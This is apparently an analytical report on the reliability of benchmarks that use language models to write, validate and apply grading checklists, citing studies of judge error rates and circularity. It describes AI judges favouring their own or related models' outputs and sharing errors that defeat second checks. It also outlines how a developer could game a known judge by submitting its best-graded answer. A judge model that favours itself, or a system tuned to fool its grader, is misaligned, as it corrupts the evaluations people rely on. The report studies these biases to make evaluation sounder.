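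Dhole and Agichtein also scored the physicians' answers to 300 questions with both kinds of rubric and measured how well the scores agreed. The rank correlation with scores from the physicians' rubrics was 0.43 for rubrics written without examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.50 with similar examples found by retrieval. The model reasoned before writing in all three cases. Without that reasoning, retrieval reached 0.55, but there is no matching result for random examples. Similar examples therefore beat random ones by only about 0.03 when both were tested under the same conditions, and much of the improvement may come from showing the model what an expert rubric looks like. In the rubric for the woman in labour, for example, only one of the five negative criteria still has the wrong sign.

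*From Cases to Criteria* (2026) extends the method by using whole rubrics from past cases to decide what a new rubric should cover, then retrieving individual criteria to make each draft criterion more specific. It reports better agreement with expert rubrics than earlier automatic methods on *RubricBench* and HealthBench. Either form of retrieval needs a stock of good rubrics for similar tasks, which the builder of a new kind of benchmark may not have.

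### Would another model write the same rubric?

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) presents GER-Eval, a study of five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Each model wrote criteria for four datasets of dialogues, summaries and answers to instructions, then used those criteria to score outputs. The models usually wrote five to eight criteria for a whole dataset, and these were broad qualities such as coherence and fluency rather than specific requirements for each task.

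Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own rubrics consistently but agree much less with one another. To test consistency, they had each model score the same outputs with and without scored examples in the prompt. They describe the agreement between the two sets of scores as typically 70% to 90%, yet nine of the 20 combinations of model and dataset fall below 70%. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement was only 41% on summaries of biomedical papers. All the models were less reliable on tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

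These results do not by themselves show that a benchmark should avoid generating a rubric once and applying it to every model, because the models in GER-Eval wrote and applied the criteria and were not the ones being evaluated. A benchmark has to apply the same rubric to every evaluated model, or their scores will not be comparable. If model A has to cite sources and model B does not, B may score higher without being better.

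The results cast doubt on treating one model's rubric as neutral, since another model might write different criteria and another judge might interpret the same criteria differently. A benchmark builder can test for this by having a second model write rubrics for a sample of tasks and checking whether the ranking of the evaluated models stays the same. GER-Eval used broad criteria, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would change with narrow, task-specific ones.

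### Additions and deletions by a validator

These findings come from models that wrote whole rubrics. A validator that reviews an expert's checklist has an easier task, since it can see the existing criteria and needs to propose only a few more. The error rates therefore don't transfer directly, but we can reasonably expect the same kinds of error. For example, a validator might well suggest a specific library if asked what the experts' rubric for the Java task lacks. The nearest measurement is *RubricBench*'s refinement experiment, which found no lasting gain from further rounds, but it tested refining model-written rubrics, not adding to an expert's list.

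Deleting criteria carries a different risk, because a validator may remove useful ones. In the savings task, the experts' most important criterion is that the response ask the user a question. The user never requested one, so a validator that takes the request literally could flag this criterion as superfluous. In the Java task, it could report that admitting the code's limits contradicts the demand to handle all cases.

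There is indirect evidence that this would happen. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its lowest rating to 10.1% of the expert criteria (about 58 of 574), even though the senior reviewer was meant to have removed anything non-essential. An automatic minimality check based on those ratings would delete all of them. Some may deserve deletion, but losing sound criteria does harm. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy was ten points lower with two of the experts' criteria than with eight.

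Studies disagree about whether models are worse at proposing criteria or at choosing among them. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which generates criteria for legal work from the instructions and source documents, finds that the main limit is ranking the candidates, not generating them. A validator might then suggest the right requirement among several others but be a poor guide to which ones to keep. In Qi and colleagues' tests, however, GPT-5.2 identified wrong or needlessly strict criteria about as well as an expert, but was weaker at identifying missing ones. The legal study's models could use source documents, which may have made the right criteria easier to generate.

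TRUEBench's annotators made the final decision on every change, which protects against both risks, but a model's draft may still influence the people who work from it. Li and colleagues found that human graders agreed more with one another when they edited a model's evaluations than when they worked alone (an agreement coefficient of 0.71 versus 0.64). They warn that the drafts may also suppress legitimate differences of opinion. Their experiment concerned grades, and no one has tested whether suggested criteria have the same effect.

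A builder could test the validator's additions and deletions by taking 100 finished checklists, removing a necessary criterion from half of them and inserting an invented one in the rest. The builder would then count how often the validator restores the missing criterion, how often it removes the invented one, and how often it proposes other changes that experts reject without knowing who suggested them.

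## How much error does the model that applies the criteria add?

Even a sound checklist produces wrong scores if the judge misapplies it. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a low error rate on individual criteria can become a high error rate on whole answers.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a judge wrongly fails a satisfied criterion with probability f, and its errors are independent. An answer that meets all n criteria then passes with probability

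(1 − f)ⁿ.

If the model wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a task with 19 criteria, the median in ComplexConstraints, passes 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 68% of the time. A perfect answer passes 94% of the time with three criteria, as in the abbreviation task, and 45% of the time with 40.

The judge can also miss a violation. If it does so with probability m, an answer that breaks k criteria passes with probability

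mᵏ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If the model misses 20% of broken criteria (m) and still wrongly flags 2% of the criteria an answer meets (f), an answer that breaks one of 19 criteria passes 14% of the time, and an answer that breaks two passes 3% of the time. Most answers that wrongly pass therefore break only one criterion.

The two kinds of error partly cancel in the pass rate. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 such tasks perfectly and breaks one criterion in each of the others. The judge passes about 34 of the perfect answers and seven of the flawed ones, so the model scores 41% instead of 50%. A second model with 60 perfect answers scores 46%. The judge's errors reduce the gap between the models from ten points to about five. The order stays the same on average if the judge errs equally often on both models' answers, but this may not hold if one of the models is the judge itself or a related model.

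Errors are seldom independent, and the share of perfect answers that pass depends heavily on how the errors cluster. If the judge misreads one perfect answer in 50 and fails it on all 19 criteria, its error rate per criterion is still 2%, and 98% of perfect answers pass. If it instead wrongly fails a word limit 38% of the time and never misjudges the other 18 criteria, its average error rate is also 2%, but only 62% of perfect answers pass, the lowest share possible at that average. We therefore can't infer much about whole answers from an average error rate per criterion unless we also know which criteria the errors fall on.

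Clustering also determines whether repeated judging helps. If a judge's errors are random, taking the majority of three verdicts cuts a 2% error rate to about 0.1%, so 98% of perfect answers to 19-criterion tasks pass. But a judge that can't count will probably make the same mistake all three times.

### TRUEBench's judge against human graders

Park and colleagues compared four scoring methods on 150 answers, which five models gave to 30 tasks. Three people who had not helped build the benchmark read the instructions and answers, but not the checklists, and marked each answer as a pass or a fail. Their majority vote was the standard for judging the methods. The first three methods in the table are named after the benchmarks that use them.

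| Method | What the judge does | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | gives one mark from 1 to 10, without criteria | 0.40 |
| FLASK | gives marks from 1 to 5 for general skills such as readability, then averages them | 0.31 |
| BiGGen | gives one mark from 1 to 5, based on the task's checklist | 0.43 |
| TRUEBench | decides whether the answer meets each criterion | 0.47 |

The checklist method agreed with people more than the other methods did. Park and colleagues conclude that it can replace human graders, but they also call the agreement "low in absolute terms", which is the fairer description. If about half of the answers passed, a kappa of 0.47 means the judge and the human majority gave different verdicts on about 40 of the 150 answers.

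The method's lead is also small. The gap between 0.43 and 0.47 is about three answers, on the same assumption. Both of these methods used TRUEBench's checklists, so the comparison gives little support for the claim that separate yes-or-no verdicts are better than one overall mark. General skills did worse than no criteria by about seven answers, which hints that criteria help only when they fit the task.

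Park and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the openness of their prompts, which allow many different answers. But graders who see no checklist may disagree with it for several good reasons:

- A person who reads a 1,250-character report on climbing will probably not count the characters, and may pass it despite the limit of 1,200. Here the checklist is right.
- A scramble of letters can pass the abbreviation checklist, but a person would reject it. Here the person is right, and the checklist lacks a criterion.
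- One person may accept an abbreviation that comes with a long explanation, while another wants only the abbreviation. Neither has made a mistake.

The kappa therefore reflects the judge's mistakes, gaps in the checklists and differences of opinion. To measure the judge's mistakes alone, people would have to apply the same criteria to the same answers.

### Judges on single constraints

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), some of whom built ComplexBench, have since made that measurement in *IF-CRITIC*. They trained a small judge and compared it with larger models on 5,335 constraints from four test sets. For three sets, two annotators independently decided whether each answer met each constraint, a third person checked their work, and they settled disagreements by discussion. For the fourth, Multi-IF, code checked the constraints. The answers broke 1,275 constraints, or about 24%.

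The researchers report one F1 score for detecting met constraints and another for detecting unmet ones. Together with the number of constraints of each kind, these scores reveal how often a judge made each type of error. Let P be the number of met constraints and U the number of unmet ones. If the judge wrongly fails a of the former and misses b of the latter,

F1 on met constraints = 2(P − a) / (2P − a + b)

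F1 on unmet constraints = 2(U − b) / (2U − b + a).

The EvalCritic set, for example, has 1,005 met constraints (P) and 406 violated ones (U). OpenAI's o4-mini had an F1 score of 0.911 for met constraints and 0.753 for violated ones, so it must have wrongly marked about 60 met constraints as violated and missed about 125 violations. The table averages the F1 scores over the four sets and adds up these estimated errors. For each general model, it uses the better of two prompts.

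| Judge | F1 on met constraints | F1 on unmet constraints | Met constraints wrongly failed (estimate) | Violations missed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Critic | 0.94 | 0.79 | 5% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.93 | 0.79 | 8% | 18% |
| o4-mini | 0.93 | 0.76 | 5% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 5% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2% | 69% |

All six judges score well on met constraints, which are the majority, but they differ on unmet ones. Qwen2.5-72B rarely fails a good answer because it rarely marks any constraint as unmet. On EvalCritic, its F1 on unmet constraints was 0.36, whereas a judge that marked every constraint as unmet would have scored 0.45. IF-Critic has the best average, but its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is slight, and Gemini did better on two of the four sets.

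A 5% rate of wrongly failed constraints would be serious on a long checklist. With o4-mini as the judge, only about 36% of perfect answers to a 19-criterion task would pass if the errors were independent. This estimate can't hold for ComplexConstraints, because the best model there passed 40.4% of tasks, more than we would expect from such a judge even if every answer were perfect. The judge there was probably more accurate, perhaps because its criteria had been calibrated, or its errors were concentrated in a few answers.

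The prompting method also affects the error rate. Wen and colleagues had the general models judge constraints one at a time or all at once. Models that reason at length before answering mostly did better judging them all at once. For example, DeepSeek-R1's average over both F1 scores was 0.82 all at once and 0.80 one at a time. The other models did better judging constraints one at a time. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.79 that way and 0.77 all at once. These differences are small compared with those between models.

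### Counting, and what code can fix

This study and another from 2026 both single out counting as the weakness. One instruction in *IF-CRITIC* requires three points of no more than 12 words each. The points in the printed answer have 14, 14 and 15 words, but a judge that estimates the length could easily pass them because each is a short, fluent sentence.

To keep such mistakes out of IF-Critic's training data, Wen and colleagues had a model find the part of the answer that a length limit applies to. A program then measured that part, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its verdict using the measurement. Without this step, IF-Critic's average F1 on Multi-IF dropped from 0.90 to 0.83. On three of the four test sets, removing this step hurt performance more than removing any other single filtering step.

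Some constraints that code can check are not hard for a model. o4-mini missed only about 9% of the violations on Multi-IF, where code can verify every constraint, but about 40% on TRACE, one of the human-labelled sets. Some of that difference may come from the labels, because code can count words exactly, while people have to judge whether a text meets a looser requirement.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tested judges on violations, many of which are easy to overlook. Their test set, VifBench, has 820 English writing tasks with between two and ten constraints each. Of the ten constraint types, topic and tone require judgment, and code can check the other eight, such as word counts and required keywords. To create violations, the researchers obtained an output that met every constraint and then changed the instruction so that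 the output no longer complied. This gave them 391 compliant outputs and 429 violating ones.

GPT-4.1, shown one example of each kind and asked for a single verdict on the whole output, passed 736 of the 820 outputs (90%), although only 48% deserved it. Su and colleagues compared this with four more elaborate methods that used the same model:

| Method | Violating outputs passed, of 429 | Compliant outputs failed, of 391 |
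|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole output | 347 | 2 |
| The same, with an optimised prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 41 | 173 |
| A debate between three roles played by the model | 117 | 60 |
| The model checks each constraint separately | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF, which also uses code where it can | 23 | 18 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced total errors from 349 to 214, but it turned a lenient judge into a harsh one that failed 44% of the compliant outputs. Splitting the instruction into separate constraints worked better, with 130 errors. This supports using checklists, although here the model had to extract the constraints itself.

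NSVIF, the researchers' own method, made only 41 errors. A model first lists the constraints and writes a logical formula for how they combine, which lets the method handle instructions such as "use either a list or a table". The model then sorts the constraints. It writes a Python program for each one that code can check, such as a 200-word limit, and a question for a judge for each one that needs judgment, such as a cheerful tone. A logic solver combines the results into one verdict.

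Some of the remaining errors arise because a model writes the checking program. NSVIF passed 23 outputs that violated the constraints. In each case, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while copying it into the program, and the altered version met the constraints. A benchmark builder can prevent these errors by having ordinary software copy the text instead. NSVIF also failed 18 compliant outputs, 12 of them because of wrong judgments about topic or tone.

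NSVIF also needs a capable model. GPT-4o-mini put at least one constraint in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 instructions, and it sometimes checked for a topic such as education by searching for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF gave the right verdict on 60% of the outputs, compared with 54% for a single verdict. NSVIF's F1 on compliant outputs was lower, at 37% compared with 67%, but passing nearly every output raised the single verdict's score.

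VifBench favours code because eight of its ten constraint types are suited to it. On ComplexBench, code could check only 17% of the criteria, so a model would still have to judge most criteria in ordinary instructions. But one unreliable criterion can make the verdict on a whole answer wrong, so using code to check only the word limits could still prevent a large share of these errors.

### Is the wording of the criteria to blame?

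A judge that miscounts has misapplied a clear criterion. The criterion that the poem "avoid alliteration" was itself unclear. Builders need to know which kind of error is more common, because the first requires a better judge and the second requires rewording the criterion.

Some evidence suggests that the form of the question affects how much judges disagree. Lee et al. (2024) attribute much of the disagreement to subjective criteria combined with numerical scales. Their CheckEval method replaces each scale with a set of yes-or-no questions. In tests with 12 models as judges, this raised the average agreement between the models by 0.45, though models that agree may all be wrong.

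Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a good deal of this shared error when they compared ordinary judges with "decision models", which are cheaper systems that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. If the two kinds of system made different mistakes, each could correct the other.

Two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, and three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, applied the same written criteria to about 5,000 pairs of answers and criteria from seven benchmarks with human verdicts. On yes-or-no criteria, the three judges matched the human verdicts 76% to 79% of the time for students' chemistry answers and 70% to 80% for health advice. Even these recent models therefore disagreed with people at least a fifth of the time on such criteria, though only their cheaper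 versions were tested.

Some of a judge's errors are random. In a spot check of 82 verdicts on criteria with graded levels, two runs of Luna agreed on 71. But all the judges share many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven data sets with mostly graded criteria. The three judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been about 50%, given each judge's general tendency to give that answer on the same criterion. For Decider's most confident errors, the judges repeated 87%, compared with an expected 48%.

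These are extreme cases by design. Across all of Jev's errors on the graded criteria, the judges repeated a share 9 to 34 percentage points higher than expected, depending on the data set. That is still enough to undermine majority voting. Rao and Callison-Burch found that pooling several judges' verdicts was not clearly more accurate than using the best judge alone, and stronger models from the same companies repeated most of the same errors.

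The paper's subtitle describes the judges as "wrong in the same places", but it does not settle why. Rao and Callison-Burch consider five possible causes:

- The human raters followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention.
- All the systems read the criteria too literally.
- Their training gave them similar habits.
- They are reluctant to give top marks.
- The raters themselves disagreed, so the label was doubtful.

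The researchers say they cannot distinguish these causes with their data. The last one could matter a great deal, because where several people had rated the same answer, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. Those supposed errors may be defensible minority views. But the judges also repeated errors on cases where the raters were unanimous.

The first cause would be a fault in the criteria, and the best evidence for it comes from a set of essays by learners of English. People gave 36% of their marks at level 4 or 5, the top of the scale, while Jev and the three judges gave at most 4% of theirs at those levels. The raters' instructions may have shown them how good an essay has to be for a 4, while the models had only the written description of the level. However, Decider had the same descriptions, and in one of its settings it chose the human mark 51.0%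 of the time, almost as often as one rater matched the average of the others (51.4%). The descriptions therefore contained enough information for at least one model to do well, though the researchers can't explain why it did.

They propose two experiments that could separate the causes. One is to give the same descriptions to people without the raters' training. If they also mark the essays too low, the descriptions lack something the raters knew. The other is to show the judges a sample essay for each level. If their marks then rise to match the raters', the judges could already apply the scale and needed only an explanation of it. If the marks stay low, better wording alone is unlikely to correct them.

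## In what ways is it circular for models to help judge models?

A check is circular when its result depends on the thing it is meant to check. For example, a judge that grades its own answers will probably accept a wrong answer that it gave for lack of knowledge. People who call model-built benchmarks circular may mean any of four problems:

- Self-preference. A judge rates its own answers, or those of related models, too highly.
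- Shared errors. Two models make the same mistakes, so a second check misses what the first one missed.
- Fitting to the judge. People reword the criteria until one judge agrees with them, and the criteria then suit that judge.
- Model-influenced measurement. Researchers use a model to score a validator, or compare the validator with labels that a model influenced.

Leaving the judge model out of the ranking prevents it from favouring itself, but it can still repeat the validator's mistakes.

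### Five models with overlapping roles

Five models helped to build or score TRUEBench, and four of them also appear in its ranking.

| Model | Developer | Supplied answers for revising the checklists | Validated checklists | Judged answers | Pass rate in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | yes | no | no | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | yes | no | no | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | yes | no | no | 56.6% |
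| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | yes | yes | no | 54.9% |
| o3 | OpenAI | no | only in the F1 test | yes | not ranked |

As precautions, Park and colleagues kept the judge out of the ranking, had annotators make the final decisions on the checklists, and ran the F1 test with o3 instead of R1. The validator and the judge also come from different companies, although the researchers say they chose R1 for its reasoning ability. They acknowledge that using models for validation and scoring may still introduce bias.

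Even a small bias could change part of the ranking. Six models have pass rates between 54.9% and 57.2%, and three of them supplied answers for the revision. DeepSeek-V3 is ahead of GPT-4o by only two tasks out of 1,329. But the top model, o1, leads the next, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 9.6 points, or 128 tasks.

### A judge and its own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides early evidence of self-preference. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who had written which. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders because the order affected the choice. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the summaries were swapped, and GPT-4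 in 25%.

A model's preference for its own summaries may be justified, since GPT-4 may well write better ones than Llama 2, but two models can't both be right to prefer their own when they compare the same pairs of summaries. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 70%, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own with 60%, the total would exceed 100%, so at least one of them would have to be favouring itself. Panickssery and colleagues found totals above 100% for every pair of models.

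They also tested whether models favour their own texts because they can recognise them. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The trained versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also tended to prefer them more strongly, but the researchers caution that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. When they swapped the labels naming each summary's author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own, but only on one of the two collections.

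These models are old, and they chose between whole summaries without a checklist, so we can infer little about o3 from the size of the effect. TRUEBench also avoids this form of the problem because o3 is not one of the models it scores. But o3 could still favour o1 and GPT-4o, which come from the same company.

### A judge and its relatives

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its outputs. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The students then answered questions from two public benchmarks, and the three large models compared those answers.

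The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its related judge. Let w be a student's win rate under the judge that supplied its training data, and v its win rate under the other judge. With a as the average of w and v, the student's leakage is

(w − a) / a.

If the student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, then its average win rate, a, is 50%. Its leakage is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than 50%. The researchers average the leakage over the two students in a pair.

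For one pair of students, trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, they also varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data. The last column gives the win rates that would produce each score if the students were evenly matched.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage | Win rate with the related judge and with the other |
|---|---|---|
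| the same model | 23.6% | 62% and 38% |
| the source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% | about 60% and 40% |
| different models in the same series | 8.9% | 54% and 46% |
| different series from the same company | 2.8% | 51% and 49% |

Leakage was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, and both pairs with high scores included Gemini. The score also measures only disagreement between judges, so it can't show which judge is biased, or whether GPT-4o and Llama share a preference that Gemini lacks.

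A further experiment used human verdicts, which give better evidence of bias. Li and colleagues collected comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Errors in favour of the related model were 17.8 points more frequent than errors against it. Changing the prompt did not reduce this gap, but a correction based on a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

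Much of the leakage seems to come from style and format. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, yet a small classifier correctly identified which student wrote an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems. A narrow criterion such as a word limit should therefore leave less room for this bias than a choice between two whole answers or a judgment of whether a questionnaire is "helpful".

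These results suggest that any bias of o3 towards o1 and GPT-4o is small, but they can't be converted into points on TRUEBench, because Li and colleagues studied student models in head-to-head comparisons, while TRUEBench scores related models one answer at a time.

We can still calculate how much bias would change the ranking. Suppose o1 deserved the same pass rate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59.4%. Then 539 of its answers should have failed, and o3 must have wrongly passed 128 of them, or 24%, without making similar errors in Claude's favor. That would be a very large bias, so o1's first place is probably sound. But two wrong verdicts would be enough to tie GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3.

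### Errors that models share

Choosing a judge from an unrelated company may not remove the circularity, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. The measure works like Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 3%, so chance agreement is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also reflects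 how confident the models are.

Nine open models judged, without an answer key, written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

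Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it. Part of this is deserved, because a capable judge will resemble other capable models. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. So similarity accounts for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain.

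This may have little to do with style, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge and so tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The same can happen in TRUEBench when a criterion omits the answer, like the one on quantum computers. If o3 and the evaluated model share a misconception about the subject, the wrong answer passes.

Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. They used judges from 2024, but Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors in judges from 2026 too.

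Shared errors make a second check less useful. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of all defects, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same defects. The chance that both miss a given defect is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. With 100 defects and a miss rate of 30%, the results are:

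| Correlation r | Defects that both miss | Defects the second checker adds to the first one's 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| 0.6 | 21.6 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

At r = 0.6, the second checker finds 70% of all defects but only 28% of those the first one missed. If the excess of 9 to 34 percentage points that Rao and Callison-Burch measured also applied to missed defects, r would be about 0.13 to 0.49 in this example, and 12% to 19% of defects would get past both checkers. This is only a rough guide, because they studied judges grading answers, not validators inspecting checklists.

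BenchGuard offers a more direct comparison because it tested five auditor models on the same 24 known issues in BIXBench. Given how many issues each model found, we would expect all five to miss the same issue in about one case if their misses were independent, but this happened in four. Four is a small number, and the models may not share weaknesses, since some defects are hard for any reader to find. Either way, adding more models will reveal those defects more slowly than the models' individual success rates suggest.

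In TRUEBench, this could happen between R1 and o3. If both models took "avoid alliteration" to forbid any two neighbouring words with the same first letter, R1 would find nothing unclear in the criterion and o3 would mark good poems as failing. An annotator reading o3's verdicts could still catch this mistake, but only if one of the four sample answers revealed it. Park and colleagues don't report how often the two models make the same mistakes.

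### Criteria that fit one judge

Wherever TRUEBench's annotators disagreed with o3's verdicts, they revised the criteria to bring about agreement, so o3's agreement with them on those answers can't count as evidence that it is a good judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), treats criteria based on models' outputs as a separate class, whose validity depends on outside observation or verification. TRUEBench's revised criteria belong partly to this class.

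The revision could have helped or hurt the four models that supplied those answers, depending on which errors it corrected. For example, o1 loses a pass when annotators add a missing criterion because one of its answers wrongly passed, and gains a pass when they relax a criterion because one of its good answers wrongly failed.

Suppose two models should each pass 60 of 100 tasks, and the draft checklists produce the same number of grading errors for both. The annotators read only one model's answers. Their new criteria correct all the grading errors for that model but only half for the other.

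| Errors under the draft checklists, for each model | Both scores before revision | Revised score of the model whose answers they read | Revised score of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong passes and 4 wrong fails | 66 | 60 | 63 |
| 4 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails | 54 | 60 | 57 |

The model whose answers the annotators read gets an accurate score. An equally good model's score ends up three points too high if there are more wrong passes than wrong fails, and three points too low if there are more wrong fails.

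Park and colleagues don't say how often annotators tightened criteria and how often they relaxed them, but they suggest that the first drafts often lacked implicit constraints. Missing criteria let faulty answers pass, so the revision may have counted against the four models. The effect may also have been strong, because Park and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how much their output varies, to zero. A model then gives nearly the same answer each time, so the answers in the final ranking may closely resemble those the annotators had read.

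R1's work as a validator is more likely to have helped it. A model that flags a requirement as superfluous in a checklist may also ignore it when answering the task, so removing the requirement would raise the model's score. Likewise, a model that proposes a missing requirement may be more likely to meet it. R1 finished behind DeepSeek-V3, which validated nothing, but this doesn't rule out an advantage, because R1 might otherwise have scored even lower. The annotators controlled every change, which should have limited the effect.

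### A dispute about search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have a similar dispute. They rely on relevance judgments, which record whether a document answers a query. People traditionally make these judgments, but some researchers have proposed using language models instead, because both kinds of judgment put search engines in nearly the same order. Clarke and Dietz objected in 2024 that a search engine can use the same kind of model to sort its own results. It will then score well because its results match the judge's ratings, whether or not people find the results useful.

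Both sides can be right about the same data. Suppose human judgments rank 50 search engines, and a model's judgments produce the same order except that the 25th engine, which sorts its results with the judging model, rises to first place. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of engines, only 24 change their order. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is

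(1,201 − 24) / 1,225 = 0.96.

The two rankings agree almost perfectly, but the one based on model judgments puts the wrong engine first. Model judgments may therefore be good enough to compare engines that developers built without regard to the judge, though they may still fail once developers optimise for it.

TRUEBench's rank correlation of 0.91 with GPQA Diamond likewise would not show whether one model had gained an unfair advantage. A developer who knew that o3 was the judge could also have a model write several answers, grade them with o3 and submit the best. Nothing suggests that the developer of any ranked model did this, but leaving o3 out of the ranking would not prevent it.

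### Who checks the checker?

The last form of circularity affects the evidence that validators work. BenchGuard's main result is that five models together found 20 of the 24 known issues in BIXBench. Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of those five models, also decided which findings matched which issues. It was instructed to choose "aligned" over "partial" when in doubt if the underlying cause was the same, which favoured generous matches.

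*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* offers two replies. The researchers checked every exact match behind the main result by hand and found no wrong ones. They also had two other models repeat the matching on the same 247 pairs of findings and issues:

| Model that did the matching | Issues matched exactly, of 24 | Issues matched at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19 | 24 |
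| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 23 |

The share of issues found ranges from 71% to 83%, depending on which model did the matching. The published figure is the highest of the three, but even the lowest supports the claim that the auditors together found most of the known issues.

The manual check is the more important reply because it does not depend on a model. It covers wrong matches, which would have made the auditors look better than they were. It would not reveal genuine matches that Flash overlooked, but those would only make the published figure too low. However, BenchGuard's developers did the checking themselves, and Claude Sonnet's stricter count suggests that some matches were close calls, which an independent reviewer might have decided differently. The paper also reports the three models' agreement only across all findings, so it doesn't show whether Flash judged its own findings less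 strictly.

TRUEBench's F1 test for the validator has a related problem, because R1's reports influenced the human changes that served as labels. For example, suppose 50 checklists are defective, and R1 and the annotators together find 40 of them. Later, o3 flags 40 checklists, of which 30 are known defects, four are among the ten that R1 and the annotators missed, and six are false alarms.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
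|---|---|---|---|
| Measured against the 40 known defects | 30/40 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% | 0.75 |
| Measured against all 50 defects | 34/50 = 68% | 34/40 = 85% | 0.76 |

The incomplete labels make o3 seem better at finding defects than it is, and its flags seem less reliable than they are. In this example the two errors almost cancel out in the F1 score, so a reader could not detect them from the score, though with other numbers they might not cancel. Using o3 in place of R1 was a sensible precaution, but it could not add the missing defects to the labels.

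### The case for using models anyway

The best defence of model-based checking is that people working alone also miss defects, as BenchGuard's audits of two expert-reviewed benchmarks showed. BenchGuard attributes such oversights to "solution fixation", in which people who know the intended solution take its choices for granted and forget that the instruction doesn't mention them. A model that compares the instruction with the solution has no such familiarity with the task. People can also add unnecessary requirements. In one BIXBench task, the experts required the answer to be a decimal, not a percentage, although the judge already accepted both.

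Even a weak validator can be valuable if people and models tend to miss different defects. Suppose human reviewers miss 30% of defects. Adding a validator that misses half of all defects, independently of the reviewers, would reduce the share that everyone misses to 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. Adding a second team of reviewers that misses only 30%, but whose misses correlate with the first team's at r = 0.6, would reduce it only to 21.6%. BIXBench shows that people and models sometimes miss different things, but not that their misses are independent. Both may overlook a defect that takes rare expertise to recognise.

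A model's involvement does not by itself make a benchmark circular. The danger lies in those of its decisions that nobody checks. In TRUEBench, the chance that someone would notice a mistake varies from one step to the next:

| Mistake | Who could notice it |
|---|---|
| R1 flags a sound checklist | the annotator who reads the report |
| R1 passes a defective checklist | an annotator who rechecks it, using the other flags as a guide |
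| o3 misjudges an answer during the revision | the annotator who reads the same answer |
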